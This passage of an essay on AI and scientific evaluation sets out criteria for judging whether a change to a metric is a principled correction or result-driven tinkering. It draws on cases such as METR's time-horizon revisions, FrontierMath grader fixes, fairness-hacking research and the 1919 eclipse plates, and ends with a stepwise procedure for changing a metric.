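One test is whether the evaluator would have made the same change if the result had been different, for example whether they would still have excluded the time-outs if the model had scored 88%. If not, the result influenced the change. METR's March 2026 correction to its curve-fitting does well on this test because it made the newest models look weaker.

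Nobody can observe what someone would have done if the results had been different, and sincere people can be wrong about themselves, so the next best evidence is their record. If a company has tested dozens of models, outsiders can ask which results led it to re-examine the grader. If it did so after nine of its ten worst results and only one of its ten best, its published scores would be too high on average even if every correction were sound.

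A change can fail this criterion and still be right. An evaluator who checks the answer key only because a score looks low may find that the key is wrong, and she should keep the correction despite her reason for checking. The criterion can also pass a bad change. If a test is meant to measure research ability, someone who always deletes questions that take more than an hour to check, whatever the scores, is consistent but makes the test a worse measure of that ability.

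### It applies to every system and to past results

A principled correction applies to every result affected by the error. If an evaluator applies a new rule only to the latest model, its score may differ from earlier models' scores because the rule changed. Epoch AI avoided this problem when it fixed the grader for one FrontierMath problem by regrading the answers from all its earlier runs.

A rule can favor one model even when it is applied to every model. Suppose one model gets 380 of 500 questions right, gets 95 wrong, and runs out of time on 25. A rival gets 390 right, gets 108 wrong, and runs out of time on two. If time-outs count as wrong, the rival leads by 78% to 76%. If the evaluator drops time-outs for both, the first model leads by 80% to 78.3%. The first model's developer could therefore gain the lead by proposing the new rule and applying it consistently to both models.

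A sound change can leave some earlier results unrescored for practical reasons. METR rescored only 14 of 33 models when it revised its set of tasks, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others.

### The evaluators report both figures

When an evaluator publishes the old and new figures side by side, readers can see how much the change mattered. OpenAI did this when it gave GPT-4.1's score on a test of long conversations under two graders. If a company claims that its model scores above 75%, and the score is 76% under the old rule and 80% under the new one, the claim is true under both, so readers don't need to decide which rule is better.

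Sometimes the old figure doesn't exist. In one study of neural networks, the registered exclusion rule turned out to exclude every case, which left no result to report. Publishing two figures can also mislead. A developer might try 20 new scoring rules, then publish the old score next to the best of the new ones without disclosing the other 19.

A *multiverse analysis*, which Steegen and colleagues introduced to psychology in 2016, would include those 19. The researcher lists every choice in the analysis and the defensible options for each, then runs all the combinations. Three choices with four options each give 64 results. A *specification curve* graphs such results, usually from lowest to highest, with marks underneath for the options behind each one. Readers can see from the marks whether all the high scores depend on one exclusion rule.

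### Fairness hacking

Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) used the method in *One Model Many Scores* to study whether machine-learning models predicted public health insurance coverage equally well for low-income Americans of different racial groups. For each group, they calculated the share of insured people the model correctly identified and the share of uninsured people it wrongly labelled as insured. They found the largest gap between groups on each measure and reported the bigger of the two. On this metric, 0 is perfectly fair and 1 is as unfair as possible.

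By varying nine choices in the design, such as whether the model could see a person's race, they produced 61,440 models. Then they evaluated each finished model in 28 ways by combining three further choices:

- They compared every racial group separately, or the largest group with everyone else.
- They kept small groups in the test data, or left out those that the developer had left out of training.
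- They used the full test data or one of six subsets, such as people in Los Angeles or US citizens.

Simson and colleagues evaluated the fairness of each model in 28 ways. The fairness metric varied by at least 0.9 across these evaluations for 94.51% of the models, and it covered the whole range from 0 to 1 for 5.8%. A model with a typical amount of variation scored a poor 0.638 under the researchers' standard evaluation and a perfect 0 under another, although the model and its predictions were the same. The researchers use the term *fairness hacking* for picking an evaluation to make a discriminatory model look fair.

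These numbers are a better measure of how much room a dishonest developer would have than of how uncertain an honest one should be. The smallest racial group made up about 0.01% of the training data. If the share is similar in a test set of 50,000 people, the group would have five members, and a couple of errors could swing its rate from one extreme to the other. When the metric takes the largest gap between any two groups, this noise can push it close to 1. A score for Los Angeles also measures something different from a score for everyone. Simson and colleagues strongly discourage leaving out small groups, but they included the option because people do it.

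### Should a multiverse include poor measures?

Del Giudice and Gangestad think that in many multiverse analyses, researchers treat options as equally good without checking, and the bad combinations multiply. Five yes-or-no choices give 32 versions of an analysis. If one option is better each time, only one version uses the better option throughout. With three options per choice, one of them best, it is one version in 243.

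They simulated a study of inflammation and depression with a true effect of 0.20, then analysed the data as a careless researcher might, using 19 ways to measure inflammation, 16 sets of control variables and four rules for outliers. The median of the resulting 1,216 estimates was 0.01. Only 27% were statistically significant, and some of those pointed in the wrong direction. A researcher who trusted the median would have concluded that inflammation had no effect on depression.

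A published study of teenagers' well-being and their use of digital technology had a similar problem, because it included more than 15,000 shortened versions of its questionnaires. Del Giudice and Gangestad estimate that one full 25-item questionnaire had a reliability of about 0.80, meaning that 80% of the variation in scores was signal and the rest noise. The reliability of a single item was about 0.14. In AI evaluation, averaging a good grader's scores with those of a grader that usually gets disputed answers wrong would be just as unhelpful.

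The reply is that somebody has to decide which options are poor. *The Many Worlds of Analysis* argues that one true model of how the data arose may exist in theory, but researchers almost never know it. If they can delete the options they consider inferior, they regain the freedom the multiverse was supposed to remove.

Del Giudice and Gangestad argue that researchers must justify every exclusion with evidence or theory. Applying this standard to their simulated data, they discarded about 99% of the versions of the analysis and kept two sets of six. They needed two sets because they couldn't tell whether fatigue was a step between inflammation and depression or a result of both, and they reported the sets separately instead of averaging them.

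Reducing a multiverse to its median also creates much of the danger. In the simulation, the specification curve showed that estimates tended to be negative when the analysis controlled for fatigue and positive when it didn't. A reader who looked at the curve would have known to ask about fatigue.

The two sides can mostly agree on how to handle a changed metric. An evaluator should leave out versions of the metric that estimate a different quantity, and versions that look worse on evidence unrelated to the result. She should do this before running the rest, then publish everything she runs. This usually leaves a handful of versions, which is often enough. METR, for example, recalculated one model's 12-hour time horizon with several other plausible curves, which showed how much the estimate depended on the choice of curve.

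### Someone without a stake made the decision

A person who gains nothing from a change has no reason to bias it, so it matters who dropped the eclipse plates. Critics had blamed Arthur Eddington, who led the Principe expedition and was an enthusiast for relativity. Kennefick went through the surviving papers and found no sign that Eddington took part in analysing the Sobral data. Dyson, who was sceptical of the theory, made the decision. He later wrote that the result "was contrary to my expectations".

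Eddington changed his own method at Principe. Clouds left him with so few stars that he took his estimate of the magnification from photographs of a different part of the sky, which he hadn't planned to do. A reader who distrusts this change can ignore the Principe result, which was only about 1.6 standard errors above Newton's prediction, and rely on the result from the 4-inch lens at Sobral, which was more than six standard errors above it.

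People with a stake in the outcome are often right, and they may be the only ones who care enough to look for problems. Datacurve had a rival benchmark to promote when it criticised SWE-bench Pro's graders, but OpenAI's later audit confirmed that the problem was real. A disinterested outsider may not know enough about the test to notice when a change damages it.

Rubin explains that Popper thought science gets its objectivity from the "friendly-hostile cooperation of scientists", in which people with different biases attack one another's work. The eclipse result faced that kind of scrutiny. Mayo points out that Newton's many defenders would have objected to the missing plates if they could have found good grounds. An AI developer could get similar scrutiny by asking a competitor, or a critic who expects the opposite result, to look for faults in a proposed change before it takes effect.

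### The claim could still have failed

Some rules make failure impossible. Mayo imagines a pollster who concludes that at least half the population approves of the president, whatever the sample shows. That poll is uninformative even when the president is popular, and so is a safety threshold that rises every time a model reaches it.

Not every number needs to have been at risk of failure, though. Mayo gives the example of averaging her students' admission test scores. Suppose the average is 1121. The calculation was bound to produce some average, so the data behind it could not have counted against that claim, but the claim is still correct. The same is true when an evaluator reports "76% under this rule". If she goes on to claim that the model is safe or better than its rival, that claim does need to have been at risk of failure.

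For those claims, it matters how likely a false claim was to fail, counting every rule that the evaluator would have been willing to switch to. The mere possibility of failure is too weak a requirement. A developer who picks the best of five comparisons could still have failed, but a false claim would have been more likely to fail if she had fixed one comparison in advance.

### Which criteria are necessary?

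To judge whether a new metric is better, critics need to examine the reason for the change and the evidence for it. A change made without an independent reason might happen to improve the metric, but nobody would be entitled to call it a correction. The reason is sufficient if it concerns the construct being measured, someone has checked it, and the new rule doesn't introduce worse faults. When the change involves dropping or re-marking cases, the evaluator also has to look for errors that helped the score as well as errors that hurt it. The date of the change and the motives behind it don't matter to this judgment, because a wrong answer key is wrong no matter who finds the error or when.

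A change to a metric is unbiased if the evaluators would have made the same change after the opposite result. Claiming that they would have is therefore closer to restating that the change was unbiased than to giving evidence for it. Timing, blinding and the evaluators' stakes in the result can provide evidence either way. If the evaluators didn't know the result and couldn't guess the direction of the effect, the result didn't influence the change. Dyson's decision shows that evaluators can also be unbiased without being blinded. A late change by an interested party is grounds for suspicion, but not proof of bias.

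Rubin discusses an example from Mayo and the statistician David Cox in which a researcher plans to study how y depends on x but ends up comparing their logarithms. If she switched because the logarithms gave a more significant result, she should adjust her p-value for the selection. If she switched because their relationship was closer to a straight line, she needn't. When the logarithms give both a more significant result and a straighter line, readers would have to know why she switched. Rubin uses this to defend Popper's view that private motives have no place in judging a test. That view is right about which analysis suits the data better but wrong about how surprising the p-value is, because that depends on how she would have chosen with other data.

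Readers often have to accept a new metric while doubting the result reported with it. If a developer finds a real fault in her metric because she disliked her score, she should keep the correction and test her claim again on new questions. Nobody can prove what her motives were, but testing on new data makes them irrelevant.

Evaluators always need to disclose a change to a metric, because concealing even an excellent correction presents a new claim as the old one. They need to apply the change to every system when comparing systems, but not when making a claim about only one. Publishing both the old and new figures is good practice wherever the old one still exists.

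### The criteria applied to earlier cases

Some of these entries are judgements from incomplete evidence, especially those about what people would have done.

| Criterion | FrontierMath, June 2026 corrections | Retiring SWE-bench Verified | METR's curve-fitting fix | METR's Time Horizon 1.1 | Protzko's 86% replication rate | Anthropic ends its unilateral pause commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
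| Before the results | No | No | No | No | No, according to the journal | Partly |
| Blind to its effect | Unclear | No | Unclear | Unclear | No, according to the journal | No |
| Independent reason | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Yes, but about rivals |
| Same after the opposite result | Probably | Doubtful | Probably | Probably | Unclear | Doubtful |
| All systems and past results | Largely | No rescoring | Yes | 14 of 33 models | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
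| Old and new versions public | Yes | No new score | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No stake | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Could still have failed | Yes | No score to test | Yes | Yes | Less easily | Less easily |
| Verdict | Correction | Sound decision, but no basis for a higher score | Correction | Open and reasonable redefinition | Weak support for the headline claim | Openly withdrawn promise, not a correction |

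The reasons for the changes separate these cases better than the timing does, because almost all of the changes came after the results. Epoch AI and METR found faults that other people could check. Anthropic's main reason was that its competitors might not pause, which may be a good reason to change a policy but doesn't show that the old threshold was a bad measure. In the medical trials that COMPare examined, the new outcomes that researchers added without declaring them don't count as principled corrections, even if some were better measures than the planned ones.

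### Steps for changing a metric

Someone who is about to change a metric can avoid most of these disputes by working in this order:

1. Write down the construct, the claim that depends on the metric, and the result under the current rule. Record who has already seen which results.
2. Describe the fault, along with something else that should be true if the fault is real. If there is no fault and the aim is to measure something different, call the change a redefinition.
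3. Look for the fault among good results as well as bad ones, and include some sound cases to see how often the reviewers raise a false alarm.
4. Choose the new rule with scores and model names hidden. If it is too late for that, ask someone who expects the opposite result to criticise the rule.
5. Give the new version its own number, keep the old one, and rescore every system whose answers are still available. Rerun the systems if the questions or settings have changed.
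6. Publish the old result, the new result and the results under any other rules that were tried or that a reasonable critic might prefer.
7. If the claim holds under the new rule but not the old one, test it on fresh data before relying on it.
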